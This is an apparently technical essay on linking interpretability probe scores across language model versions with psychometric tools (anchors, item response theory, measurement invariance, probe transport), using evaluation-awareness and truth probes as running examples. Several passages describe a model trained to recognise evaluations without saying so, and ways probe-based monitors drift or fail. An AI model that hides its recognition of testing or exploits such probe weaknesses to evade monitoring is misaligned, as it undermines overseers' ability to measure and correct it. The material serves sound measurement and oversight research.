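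*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a model modified to put a special marker in its answer when it recognises an evaluation. Telling the model that it was being evaluated raised the marker rate from 5.0% to 94.3% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, but only from 0.2% to 0.4% on scenarios where it acts as an agent, which differ greatly from its training data. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the rate was 99.7% with no statement about the setting. Telling the model that it was in deployment lowered the rate only to 98.3%, while telling it that this was not an evaluation lowered the rate to 0.1%. The same instruction therefore doesn't put every prompt at the same level, and two instructions that seem equivalent can differ greatly in strength.

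A fourth option is to keep the text the same and inject a vector into the activations. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues did this across pretraining checkpoints of OLMo 3 in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026). They altered the activations for one of nine sentences and asked the model which sentence it was. They set the vector's length as a multiple of the median activation length, so a strength of 4 always means four times the median. Injecting a vector of known strength could fix the unit of a probe's scale, but not its zero.

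Rubin and colleagues caution that equal relative length doesn't guarantee an equal effect. At a strength of 4, the 32-billion-parameter base model identified the altered sentence 89.6% of the time when the vector was injected at layer 0, but 37.7% of the time at layer 6. Injecting at the layer the probe reads would avoid this problem, but the score would rise by an amount that follows from the probe's weights alone, regardless of how the model processes the vector. A clean response to an injection is weak evidence that a probe reads the natural property. Even in an untrained network, a probe located the altered sentence 37.2% of the time, against 11.1% for guessing.

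Any anchor that researchers reuse or publish may leak into training data. This matters little for "Paris is the capital of France", which already appears many times in every version's training data. But if an anchor appears online in a paper about evaluation awareness, a new version may learn to associate it with testing. The anchor's score would then rise, and the link would subtract that rise from the target prompts' scores, hiding a real increase in them.

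Training text can have a large effect of this kind. In a study by Nutter and colleagues, training Qwen3-14B on synthetic documents that mentioned invented organisations and AI systems raised its stated belief that these were real from 25% to 95%. One precaution is to keep half the anchors private. If scores on the published half rise by 0.3 more than scores on the private half, the published anchors have probably leaked into the training data, and the researcher can fit the link on the private half alone.

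### Detecting anchor drift

Drift that affects only some anchors can be detected. Psychometricians have many tools for the same problem in exams, which they call differential item functioning. It occurs when people of equal ability in two groups perform differently on a question.

The simplest check for probe scores is an outlier test. The researcher converts each anchor's new score to the old scale, subtracts its old score, and looks for differences far from the rest. The median and interquartile range are safer for judging this than the mean and standard deviation, which a few badly drifted anchors can distort.

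The Mantel-Haenszel test compares how groups answer one item after matching respondents on their other answers. It needs many respondents in each group, but a model version is only one respondent. A researcher could instead place every anchor after 200 different opening passages and treat each passage as a respondent. A probe score above a chosen cutoff counts as a positive answer. For each anchor, the researcher then sorts the passages by how many of the other anchors score above the cutoff when placed after them.

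| Other anchors above the cut | Suspect anchor above, old version | Suspect anchor above, new version |
|---|---|---|
| Few | 20 of 100 | 20 of 50 |
| Many | 60 of 100 | 120 of 150 |

Without matching, the odds of the suspect anchor scoring above the cut are 3.5 times as high in the new version. Within each row they are 2.7 times as high, so the Mantel-Haenszel estimate, which combines the rows, is also 2.7. Part of the rise is therefore shared by all the anchors, but most of it is specific to this one. Wallin and Huang write in *Differential Item Functioning* (2026) that the Mantel-Haenszel test works best when the difference is about the same at every level. Logistic regression can also detect differences that grow or shrink along the scale.

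Both checks compare each anchor with the others, so a bad set can make a good anchor look faulty. Wallin and Huang give an example with five questions. Three are unchanged between groups, while the fourth and fifth are easier for the second group by 0.6 and 0.8 on the log-odds scale. An examiner who assumes the fifth question is unchanged will conclude that the second group is 0.8 more able and that the three unchanged questions have become harder by 0.8. The answers fit this account as well as the true one. Setting the median change to zero gives the correct result here only because most of the questions are unchanged. If three of the five had become easier by 0.8, this method would make the two unchanged questions look faulty.

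The same thing happens with real exams. *Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance* (2024) compares two groups of students who took a 13-question exam in back-to-back sessions. With the first question as the anchor, all but one of the others appeared to differ in difficulty between the groups. A better candidate was a question where everyone solved three linear equations and only the coefficients varied, which gave good reason to expect it to work the same way for both groups. An automatic selection method chose a different question and led to much the same conclusions.

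Examiners often purify a set of anchors by removing the questions that a first test flags, recalculating the link and testing again. *A New Stopping Criterion for Rasch Trees* describes versions that do this once or repeatedly. Purification assumes a reasonably large set of sound questions, as *DIF Statistical Inference Without Knowing Anchoring Items* points out. The first test can compare each question with all the others. This works if the drifts cancel out, but *Anchor Point Selection* reports a severe increase in false alarms if they don't.

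None of these methods can detect a drift that all the anchors share. In the worked example, suppose the new readout turns a true level *x* into *a* + 1.25*x*. If the anchors' true mean stayed at 0.2, *a* must be 0.45 to give their new mean score of 0.7. If their true mean rose to 0.5, *a* must be 0.075. Every anchor gets the same score in both cases, so the anchor scores can't show whether the target prompts rose by 0.4, as in the first case, or by 0.7, as in the second.

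Wallin and Huang show that, in general, the distribution of answers doesn't change if everyone in one group gains the same amount of ability and every question becomes harder for that group by a matching amount. Drift tests rely on differences between anchors, so they can't detect a drift that all the anchors share. Adding more anchors of the same kind makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the error caused by shared drift.

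Using different kinds of anchors offers some protection against shared drift, because a single cause is less likely to move all their scores equally. Leakage might raise scores on published test questions but not on an injected vector, while a change in activation length might affect the injected vector's score but not the questions' scores. If links fitted separately on statements, transcripts and injections all give a gap near 0.4, shared drift is less plausible, though still possible.

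### Testing the method on models with known changes

Researchers can also test a set of anchors on models they have altered themselves. They would fine-tune one copy of the model on text unrelated to the construct, and after linking, its scores on the target prompts should not change. They would train another to raise the construct in the target prompts by small, medium and large amounts, and the linked scores should rise in that order. A third would get both kinds of training, to check that the link removes the effect of the unrelated text and keeps the change in the construct. Two studies from late 2026 did part of this by applying probes from an unmodified model to deliberately altered versions, but they did not link the scores.

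The main difficulty is knowing how much of the construct the altered model has. The evaluation-awareness study addressed this with its marker. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 synthetic documents describing models that emit the marker whenever they believe they are being evaluated, then trained the model to stop mentioning evaluations in its reasoning. The marker labels each prompt, and the researchers tested whether ten probes from the original model could predict that label from activations earlier in the response.

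The best probe was trained on reasoning in which the original model mentioned being tested. Its median AUROC across four benchmarks, measured just before the model began to reason, was 0.661. Its AUROC was 0.794 on real user conversations but about 0.5 on two of the other benchmarks. The four probes built from prompts that state the context outright, such as "You are talking to an AI evaluator", did no better than guessing, with medians between 0.45 and 0.56. A direction found with such instructed anchors separates announced tests from announced conversations, so it may miss a model's recognition that it is being tested when no prompt says so.

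The study can't show that fine-tuning broke the probes, because the original model doesn't emit the marker, so there is no baseline for the same task. The marker is also a narrow label. It correlates with whether the original model's output mentioned answering a test question (rank correlation 0.42), but not with whether the output raised the possibility that someone was evaluating the model (−0.09).

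Other behavioural labels can also conflict. The study cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time when asked afterwards, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5, while the rate of spontaneous mentions of being evaluated fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. A researcher validating the probe against spontaneous mentions would have expected its scores to fall.

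In their belief study, Nutter and colleagues altered Qwen3-14B to two degrees. They trained some copies of the finished model directly on the synthetic documents. For others, they trained the earlier base model on the documents and added the resulting weight changes to the finished model. This second method, which they call grafting, does less damage. They applied the truth probes to statements that various things exist, none related to the training documents. Some of these things were real, such as penicillin, and some were made up for the study, such as a drug called tavoxidine. As a separate check, they measured how likely the model was to complete a sentence by calling each thing real.

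| Average belief that the things are real | Unmodified | Grafted | Trained directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, real things | 76% | 67% | 60% |
| Probe, made-up things | 45% | 48% | 50% |
| Sentence completion, real things | 91.3% | 90.9% | 91.5% |
| Sentence completion, made-up things | 5.7% | 22.8% | 60.1% |

The raw probe readings suggest that the altered models mainly lost belief in real things, but the completions suggest that this belief held steady and the models came to accept made-up things as real.

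Anchoring the probe on the real things largely resolves the conflict. Adding 9 points to the grafted models' readings and 16 to the directly trained models' readings returns the real things to 76%. The made-up things then rise from 45% to 57% in the grafted models and 66% in the directly trained ones, so the three kinds of model are in the same order as in the completions. The increases are smaller than in the completions, but the two measures have different scales.

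However, a researcher who chose statements of fixed truth as anchors might well have used both groups, since tavoxidine has never existed and never will. A linear link through both would convert 60% back to 76% and 50% back to 45%, so nothing would appear to have changed, and the researcher would mistake the models' new credulity for a shrunken scale. Fixed truth is not enough to make a statement an anchor. The real things work as anchors because the completions give independent evidence that the models' belief in them stayed the same.

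## Linking with item response theory

The methods described so far reduce the anchor prompts to a mean and a standard deviation, or to one pooled distribution. Item response theory (IRT) instead gives each prompt its own parameters and each examinee a level on a hidden scale. This lets examiners compare people who answered different questions. *Item Response Theory* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) lists linking tests among the main uses of IRT. In most of this section, the examinees are model versions.

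### The two-parameter curve

Call a version's level of the property θ. Suppose the property is evaluation awareness, and a prompt counts as positive when its probe score is above a fixed cut. The two-parameter logistic model gives the probability of a positive result, over small variations such as different opening text, as

*P* = 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

The difficulty *b* is the level θ at which this probability is 50%. A stock benchmark question has a low difficulty if even versions that barely recognise tests react to it, and a realistic scenario has a high one. The discrimination *a* sets how steeply the curve rises. With *b* = 0, a version at θ = 1 gives a positive result 73% of the time if *a* is 1, and 88% of the time if *a* is 2. A prompt with *a* near zero gives positive results at almost the same rate in every version, so it is of little use for estimating θ.

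Cutting the scores into positives and negatives throws information away, since a cut at 1.1 treats 1.2 and 2.0 alike. Samejima (1973), in *Homogeneous Case of the Continuous Response Model*, extended the theory to continuous responses. Li and Shin (2025), in *An Extended Two-Parameter Logistic Item Response Model to Handle Continuous Responses*, explain that her model takes a scale of ordered categories and lets their number go to infinity. It assumes that responses follow a normal distribution after a logit transformation, which stretches a bounded range over the whole number line. For a logistic probe, the logit of the predicted probability is simply the probe score *s*, so researchers can skip the transformation and model the score directly:

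*s* = λθ + ν + error

This is the linear factor model, in which the loading λ corresponds to the discrimination and ν is the prompt's intercept. *Item Response Thresholds Models* derives the same straight-line relationship as a special case of a wider family. The difficulty is *b* = −ν/λ, the level at which the expected score is zero. A prompt with a loading of 0.8 and an intercept of −0.4 has a difficulty of 0.5.

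*Continuous Rating Scale Analytics (CoRSA)* points out that an item in Samejima's continuous model is equally informative at every level. A yes/no item, by contrast, is most informative about examinees near its difficulty. Samejima's model implies that the same prompts measure a far more aware version as precisely as an ordinary one. Researchers should doubt this if they have never observed scores in that range.

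Loadings can help distinguish a change in θ from a shift in the probe's offset, which the earlier methods could not do. Suppose three prompts have loadings of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. If θ rises by 0.8, their expected scores rise by 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2. If only the probe's offset rises by 0.8, all three scores rise by 0.8. The average rise is the same in both cases, but the rises differ across prompts only when θ changes. This works only if the loadings differ, the researcher has learned them from versions in which the readout did not change, and the update did not change them.

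### A scale with no fixed zero or unit

The level θ enters the two-parameter curve only through *a*(θ − *b*). Now replace every level and parameter as follows:

θ* = *A*θ + *B*, *b** = *Ab* + *B*, *a** = *a*/*A*

Then *a**(θ* − *b**) = (*a*/*A*)(*A*θ + *B* − *Ab* − *B*) = *a*(θ − *b*), so every predicted probability stays the same. We therefore can't use the data to choose between the two scales, just as we can't use weather records to decide whether Celsius or Fahrenheit is correct. The same holds for the linear factor model, with λ* = λ/*A*.

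The scale in IRT is arbitrary, so software commonly gives the group of examinees a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If a researcher calibrates the checkpoints of two model families separately this way, both families will average zero whatever their true levels. The researcher can recover the difference from prompts that both families received, because those prompts have difficulty estimates on both scales.

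### Finding A and B

Weeks (2010), in *plink*, a guide to a software package for linking, sets out the standard methods. The simplest is mean/sigma, which uses only the difficulties of the shared prompts. To convert from the first family's scale to the second's,

*A* = σ(*b*₂)/σ(*b*₁), *B* = μ(*b*₂) − *A*μ(*b*₁)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over the shared prompts. Take five of them:

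| Prompt | Difficulty, first family | Difficulty, second family | Second family, if prompt 5 drifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| 3 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

Without drift, the standard deviations are 0.71 and 0.85, so *A* is 1.2 and *B* is 0.3. A checkpoint at θ = 1 in the first family is at 1.2 × 1 + 0.3 = 1.5 on the second family's scale. The first family's average checkpoint is at zero on its own scale and 0.3 on the second family's, so the first family has slightly more of the property on average.

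If the difficulty of prompt 5 drifts to 2.7 in the second family, *A* rises to about 1.75 and *B* to 0.54, and θ = 1 becomes about 2.29. One faulty prompt in five has moved the result by 0.79. Under the new link, the expected difficulty of prompt 5 is 2.29, which differs from its actual value by 0.41. The expected difficulty of prompt 4 is 1.41, which differs from its actual value of 0.9 by 0.51. A researcher who discards the worst-fitting prompt will therefore discard a sound one.

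Mean/mean linking takes the unit from the discriminations instead, with *A* = μ(*a*₁)/μ(*a*₂), and calculates *B* as before. Suppose all five prompts have a discrimination of 1.2 in the first family and 1.0 in the second. If the drift changes only the difficulty of prompt 5, *A* is still 1.2 and θ = 1 becomes 1.74. If the drift also changed prompt 5's discrimination, the unit would be wrong as well.

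Two further methods compare whole curves. Haebara's method chooses the *A* and *B* that minimise the squared gaps between each prompt's converted curve and its curve in the other family, over a range of levels. The Stocking–Lord method adds up the curves of all the shared prompts before comparing the totals, so a curve that is too high can offset one that is too low. Weeks describes symmetric versions of both methods, which measure the gaps on each family's scale in turn because both sets of parameters contain error.

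With the discriminations above and the most weight on levels near the second family's average, both methods convert θ = 1 to about 1.8 after the drift. The drift affects them less than it affects mean/sigma because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, which limits the influence of any one prompt. Probe scores have no such limit under the linear factor model, because its curves are straight lines and the gap between two lines grows indefinitely with the drift.

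Concurrent calibration does not need *A* and *B*, because the researcher fits both families in one run and gives each shared prompt a single set of parameters. *IRT Equating using mirt* describes a compromise, anchored calibration, which calibrates one group first and then holds the shared items at those values for the second. Concurrent calibration uses the data more fully, but *A Comparison of Linking and Concurrent Calibration Under Item Response Theory* (1998) found smaller errors from separate calibration and curve matching when there were few shared items. Separate calibration also yields two difficulties for each shared prompt, which a researcher can plot against each other to find prompts that have drifted. Concurrent calibration estimates only one difficulty per shared prompt, so drift shows up only as poor fit.

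Insensitive prompts can also distort the methods that average difficulties. Because *b* is −ν/λ, a loading near zero can make its magnitude very large. Takayama and Shimizu (2026) encountered this problem in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* when they fitted IRT models to the multiple-choice exam MMLU. On high school mathematics, 121 of the 270 questions had an estimated discrimination of zero. They caution that a single such item can dominate an average of the difficulties. Researchers should drop these prompts before linking probe scores.

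### Too few models, too closely related

Exam boards estimate item parameters from thousands of candidates. In Takayama and Shimizu's simulations, the error in those parameters fell with the square root of the number of language models, so halving the error required four times as many models. Asking one model the same question repeatedly reduces the noise in its answer but doesn't increase the number of respondents.

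With 17 checkpoints in each family, the example would be barely workable. Suppose each prompt's score correlates at 0.8 with the true levels and, unrealistically, that the researcher knows those levels exactly. The standard error of *B* is then roughly 0.16, so an estimate of 0.3 is a little under two standard errors from zero. With four models in each family, the standard error is about 0.33, which is larger than the estimate.

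In Takayama and Shimizu's simulations, continuous scores improved the item parameter estimates. Adding 50 models with fractional responses to 100 models with right-or-wrong answers helped slightly more than adding another 100 models with right-or-wrong answers. This result depended on their assumption that fractional responses are less noisy.

Complicated item response models make the shortage worse. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) found that an earlier method for shortening benchmarks, which estimated up to 15 hidden traits from 395 language models, fitted badly on all five benchmarks they examined. Their own calibration used more than 3,000 language models and one trait per benchmark, and its fit was acceptable or good throughout.

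These calculations assume that the models are independent, but successive checkpoints of one training run are not independent. If the errors of neighbouring checkpoints correlate at 0.5, and the correlation fades steadily with distance, 17 checkpoints estimate an average about as precisely as six independent ones would. At a correlation of 0.9, they are equivalent to fewer than two. Takayama and Shimizu give the same warning about their leaderboard data, where many of the 6,544 entries are variants of one another.

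Checkpoints create another problem that more data would not fix. Many things change steadily during training, including the norm of the activations, so scores may rise together on every prompt for reasons unrelated to the property. A factor model fitted to a series of checkpoints captures whatever the scores have in common, so its factor may reflect training time, which the researcher would then label evaluation awareness.

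Using the curve also means assuming that one number describes each version, which is hard to reconcile with Noël's finding that a change of wording can reverse the ranking of models. The curve can fit opposite rankings only if some items have negative discrimination, meaning that versions with more of the property get lower scores on them. According to *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Ensembles using Item Response Theory* (2021), examiners remove such items before fitting the model, but doing the same with probes could remove the evidence against a single scale.

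Language models show the same problem in their answers. On one MMLU subject, Takayama and Shimizu found that models with similar average scores fell into separate bands when plotted against estimated ability, and one band consisted mostly of models derived from Mistral. Weighting questions by discrimination nearly merged the bands, but they point out that the method of estimating ability almost guarantees this, so the merging doesn't show that the families no longer differ.

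A related assumption is local independence, which means that once we know a version's level, its score on one prompt doesn't help predict its score on another. Paraphrases violate this assumption because a version that scores unexpectedly high or low on one will probably do the same on the rest. If the errors that remain after accounting for level correlate at 0.3 across 20 similar prompts, averaging those prompts is no more precise than averaging three unrelated ones. *CalibratedRubric* (2026) recommends a standard check, Yen's *Q*₃, which correlates these errors for each pair of items across examinees. With 17 versions, however, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.25, so the check would often miss a true value of 0.3.

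### Prompts as examinees, probes as items

Researchers can get around the shortage of examinees by treating each prompt as an examinee with its own θ. The items are then a bank of probes for the same property, each trained on a different wording. A thousand prompts scored by ten probes provide plenty of data for estimating ten loadings and ten intercepts.

Several studies outside probing have arranged their data this way. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) examines language models that grade texts. Each text has a hidden quality, and each variant of the grading instructions, such as a paraphrase or a version with a typo, has its own discrimination and thresholds. *Comprehensive Algorithm Portfolio Evaluation using Item Response Theory* (2023) treats algorithms as the items and uses Samejima's continuous model. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Ensembles*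 uses a continuous model to combine detectors of unusual data points, and a set of such detectors is even more like a bank of probes.

The estimated loadings would show which probes agree with the others, and the combined θ would depend less on any one wording. But agreement is weaker evidence than it looks when all the probes read the same activations. *CalibratedRubric* makes this point about language models used as judges, which share training data and conventions, so correlated errors can inflate their apparent consensus. Ten evaluation-awareness probes that all respond partly to formal wording would agree closely, and the estimated θ would partly measure formality.

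Linking two versions requires something common to both. If the probes are frozen, their parameters could serve as the shared items, provided the update did not change what each probe measures. Alternatively, the prompts can serve as common examinees. In the benchmark work of Li and colleagues, the common examinees were models that had all answered every question. They calibrated subsets of the questions separately, then used the models to put the subsets on one scale by a mean-sigma conversion.

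For two model versions, the same procedure matches the mean and standard deviation of the prompts' levels. This is linear equating applied to a better measure than a single probe's score, so it still removes any rise that all the prompts share.

### How researchers link benchmark scores

IRT-style linking already works on a large scale for AI capabilities. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Most models had taken only some of the benchmarks, and old benchmarks become useless for comparison once every new model gets nearly full marks. The researchers fitted

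score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is a model's capability, and *D* and α are a benchmark's difficulty and slope. Each benchmark acts as one long item. An early model and a recent one may have no informative benchmark in common, but models released between them took both the older and the newer benchmarks and so connect the two.

Their scale has the same two free constants, which they fixed by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The research group Epoch AI maintains the Epoch Capabilities Index on the same principle, and the index now draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Its *Methodology* says that the index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. These choices only set the scale's zero point and unit. The evidence for the link comes from the overlap, so Epoch AI includes a model only if it has at least four scores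 between 0.1 and 0.9, where the curve is steep enough to be informative.

Ho and colleagues tested how much their results depended on such decisions. Changing the anchor benchmark made little difference. When they repeatedly dropped random benchmarks, the median estimate of progress was 0.54 units a year, compared with 0.55 using all the benchmarks, and 95% of the estimates lay between 0.43 and 0.64. They also compared capability with time horizon, a separate measure based on how long a task takes people. Capability explained 85% of the variance in the logarithm of time horizon, while individual benchmarks with enough data explained a median of 62%.

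A single capability score doesn't fully predict how a model will do on each benchmark. Claude models did better than the Epoch Capabilities Index predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a forum post, extends the index to four skills, partly because some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for AI models. The single scale is still useful because it predicts most benchmark scores fairly well. Nobody has shown that a single scale works as well for probe readings across model versions.

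Li and colleagues also found direct evidence that benchmark questions keep their parameters when the models change. They calibrated a science benchmark without any of the 321 models in the Mixtral family, then used it to measure those models. At the strictest precision setting, the average error in ability was 0.091, compared with 0.084 for a random split of models. For models released after those in the calibration set, the error rose to 0.126. The calibration therefore worked well for an unfamiliar architecture and somewhat less well for later releases.

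Scores based on models' answers can also change with the measuring procedure. Takayama and Shimizu compared the results of 22 models on two public leaderboards that used the same MMLU questions. One leaderboard recorded the probability each model gave to the correct option, and the other recorded whether its answer was right. A model that gives the correct option a probability of 0.6 scores 0.6 on the first and usually 1 on the second. Abilities estimated from the second leaderboard tended to be higher, even with the same item parameters. Counting the most probable option as the answer on the first leaderboard removed much of the gap in average accuracy, but differences remained for individual models and subjects.

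That discrepancy could be diagnosed because both leaderboards marked answers against the same key, which does not have to be refitted for each model. A score of 0% or 100% also means the same for every model, whereas a probe score has no natural zero or unit. A leaderboard can supply thousands of examinees because benchmarks need only a model's output. A probe needs access to the activations and, unless it is frozen, labelled examples for each model version.

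The hidden quantity is also easier to interpret with test questions than with probe scores. If a model answers more new questions correctly under the same conditions, it has become better at answering such questions, and the main alternative explanation is that the answers leaked. A higher probe score is less conclusive because the score is only a sign of the property. Fitting an item response curve to probe scores gives every version a θ, but showing that this θ is evaluation awareness or harmfulness requires evidence from outside the fit.

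## What must stay the same in activation space

That evidence is easier to look for once we know which features of a model must stay the same after an update. Psychometricians study the same question for tests under the name measurement invariance. *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance* (Meredith, 1993) defines a test as invariant if people with the same true level of what it measures have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to. For probes, the groups are model versions, so prompts at the same true level should have the same distribution of scores in both versions.

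*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) applies this definition to people and language models, and gives the example of a personality test that lacks invariance between them. It concludes that either the test is flawed or personality works differently in the models, "if it exists at all".

### Four levels of invariance

Tests seldom meet the full definition, so psychometricians divide it into levels. The levels use the linear factor model from the previous section, *s* = λθ + ν + error, with prompts as examinees and probes as items. To see what the loading λ and the intercept ν correspond to inside a model, write the activation as

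*h* = *m* + θ*d* + *e*

Here *m* is the activation the version would have at θ = 0 with nothing else going on, *d* is the direction in which the activation moves when the property rises by one unit, and *e* is everything else about the prompt, such as its topic and language. The probe score *w* · *h* + *b* then becomes

*s* = (*w* · *d*)θ + (*w* · *m* + *b*) + *w* · *e*

The loading is *w* · *d*, the intercept is *w* · *m* + *b*, and the noise is *w* · *e*. The noise is the part of the score that comes from features other than the property. It isn't random, since a model gives the same prompt the same score every time.

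| Level | What both versions share | What researchers can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | A direction *d* for the property, which the probe picks up | No scores, only whether the property is there |
| Metric | Also the loading: one unit of the property moves the score equally | Differences between prompts, and regression slopes |
| Scalar | Also the intercept: zero sits at the same score | Average levels |
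| Strict | Also the variance of the noise | Alarm rates at a fixed threshold |

Meredith calls the scalar level strong factorial invariance. *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries* explains the first three levels for a European survey of people's values. If configural invariance fails, the groups' scores measure different constructs or depend on different items. *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method*, which examines a depression questionnaire, rules out comparing the scores at all in that case.

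Comparing score differences across versions requires metric invariance, meaning that the loadings are equal. Suppose two prompts score 1.0 apart in the old version and 1.5 apart in the new one. If the loadings are equal and the noise is small, the new version separates the prompts more strongly. If the loading has grown by half, the underlying difference between the prompts is unchanged. Anthropic's comparison of sadness readings across Claude models could not distinguish these cases, because subtracting a factual baseline corrects for the intercept but not the loading.

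Scalar invariance requires every difference between group averages to come from the property itself. This failed in Meredith's analysis of 12 cognitive tests taken by 86 women and 71 men. Three underlying abilities explained the results well only when he let some tests favour one sex for reasons outside those abilities. The general information test, for instance, favoured the men, which he attributes to their better education. Similarly, if one probe's average score in a bank of ten rises after a model update and the other nine don't, the rise probably comes from something specific to that probe rather than a change in the property.

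Strict invariance matters for monitors because a change in noise alone can change the false alarm rate. Suppose benign prompts have an average score of 0 in both versions and the alarm threshold is 1.5. If the noise is normally distributed, 0.13% of these prompts raise an alarm when its standard deviation is 0.5, and 6.7% do when it is 1. Meredith considers such a difference unfair in hiring and admissions because equally qualified applicants would have different chances of selection. Wu, Li and Zumbo consider strict invariance necessary for comparing constructs at all, but many survey researchers compare averages once they have scalar invariance.

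Meredith also proves that scalar invariance can't hold between groups that researchers form using the scores. Researchers form such a group when they study an update by taking the prompts that scored highest in the old version and checking how they score in the new one. Suppose both versions have a loading of 1, the prompts' true levels average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 and is unrelated between versions. Prompts that scored 2.0 in the old version have an average true level of only 1.6, because some of them scored high through noise. They will average 1.6 in the new version, so their scores will appear to fall by 0.4 even though nothing has changed.

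### The condition for equating

Equating can make up for some failures of invariance, since its whole purpose is to correct for a different unit and a different zero. To find out which failures it can't correct, compare the activations of the same input *x* in an old version A and a new version B:

*h*_B = *M* *h*_A + *c* + *r*(*x*)

The matrix *M* can rotate, stretch and mix the old activations, *c* is a shift common to all inputs, and *r*(*x*) is the remainder for input *x*. Because *r* can take any value, the equation fits any two versions of the same width, so the size of *r* is what matters.

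A frozen probe applied to version B gives

*s*_B = *w* · *h*_B + *b* = (*M*ᵀ*w*) · *h*_A + *w* · *c* + *b* + *w* · *r*(*x*)

where *M*ᵀ is the transpose of *M*. In effect, the frozen probe reads the old activations with the weights *M*ᵀ*w* in place of *w*. Split these new weights into a part along *w* and a part *q* at right angles to it, so that *M*ᵀ*w* = α*w* + *q*. Since *w* · *h*_A is *s*_A − *b*, the new score is

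*s*_B = α*s*_A + [(1 − α)*b* + *w* · *c*] + *q* · *h*_A + *w* · *r*(*x*)

The first two terms form a straight line with slope α and the bracket as its intercept. Linear equating can estimate this line and undo it. The last two terms vary from prompt to prompt. So when the activations vary in every direction, the new score is a straight-line function of the old one for all inputs only if *M*ᵀ*w* = α*w* and *w* · *r*(*x*) is negligible. The slope α must also be positive, because a negative slope would reverse the ranking of prompts.

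Many large changes satisfy this condition. If every activation becomes 1.4 times as long, α is 1.4. If an update rotates the activations only among directions at right angles to *w*, the scores don't change.

When *q* isn't zero, two prompts with the same old score can have different new scores. A conversion, whether straight or curved, assigns only one new score to each old score, so it can't be right for both prompts.

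The term *w* · *r*(*x*) can reflect a real change in the model as well as error. If the new version detects a harmful request in code that the old one missed, the activation for that prompt gains a component along *w*, which appears in *r*. If the scores fell on a perfect straight line, no prompt's score would have moved relative to the others. A rise shared by all prompts goes into *c* instead, where it looks the same as a shifted offset.

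### A 30° rotation

Take activations with only two entries and a probe that reads the first of them, so *w* = (1, 0) and *b* = 0. If the update rotates every activation by 30°, the frozen probe's new score is

*s*_B = 0.87*h*₁ − 0.5*h*₂

where *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the old entries.

| Prompt | Old score *h*₁ | Other feature *h*₂ | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | −1 | 2.23 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 0 | 1.73 |
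| 3 | 2.0 | 1 | 1.23 |
| 4 | 1.5 | −1 | 1.80 |

Prompts 1 to 3 had the same score before the update and now differ by up to 1.0. Prompt 4 used to score below prompt 2 and now scores above it. Dividing the new scores by 0.87 restores prompt 2 to 2.0 but puts prompt 1 at 2.58 and prompt 3 at 1.42.

The damage depends on both the angle and how much the activations vary in the direction the probe has started to read. A turn of 30°, which is within the range Tsatsos measured between related models, may therefore be harmless or very damaging. At that angle, if *h*₁ and *h*₂ are uncorrelated and equally spread out, the old and new scores correlate at 0.87. The correlation falls to 0.50 if *h*₂ has three times the spread of *h*₁, and rises to 0.98 if it has a third of the spread.

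### Moving the probe with the activations

A researcher who knows *M* and *c* can change the probe instead of converting its scores. If *M* is invertible, give the probe new weights *w*′ = *M*⁻ᵀ*w*, the inverse transpose of *M* applied to *w*, and a new offset *b*′ = *b* − *w*′ · *c*. On version B this transported probe gives

*w*′ · *h*_B + *b*′ = *w* · *h*_A + *b* + *w*′ · *r*(*x*) = *s*_A + *w*′ · *r*(*x*)

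If *r* = 0, every input keeps exactly its old score. In the rotation example, *w*′ is (0.87, 0.5). Prompt 1 moves from (2, −1) to (2.23, 0.13), and the transported probe scores it 0.87 × 2.23 + 0.5 × 0.13 = 2.0. The other three prompts also keep their old scores, which no rescaling of the frozen probe's scores could achieve.

The inverse can amplify small errors. If the update shrinks activations tenfold along *w*, the transported weights are ten times as large, and a leftover error of 0.05 in that direction changes the score by 0.5.

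Transport corrects for mixed-up directions, but it doesn't show whether a shared rise in scores reflects a real change in the model. If the new version represents every prompt used to estimate *M* and *c* as 0.8 more test-like, the estimate of *c* will include that rise, and the transported probe's offset will subtract it.

### Models with identical outputs

Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, give a reason why one version's last-layer activations should be close to a linear function of another's. They consider two language models that produce identical outputs on every input but may have different architectures and weights. Each model multiplies its final hidden state by a readout matrix to produce one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary.

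Lee and Kondor prove that when two models have the same logits, the final hidden states of one are an invertible linear function of the other's. The proof requires that the hidden states span the whole space and that the readout use every dimension of it. If the hidden state has 4,000 numbers and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, 4,000 independent logits are enough to recover the hidden state, because they give 4,000 linear equations in 4,000 unknowns. Since the logits are the same in both models, solving these equations for one model expresses its hidden state in terms of the other's. If the readout also has offsets, the hidden states may also differ by a constant shift, which makes the relation affine: *h*_B = *M* *h*_A + *c*, with *r* = 0.

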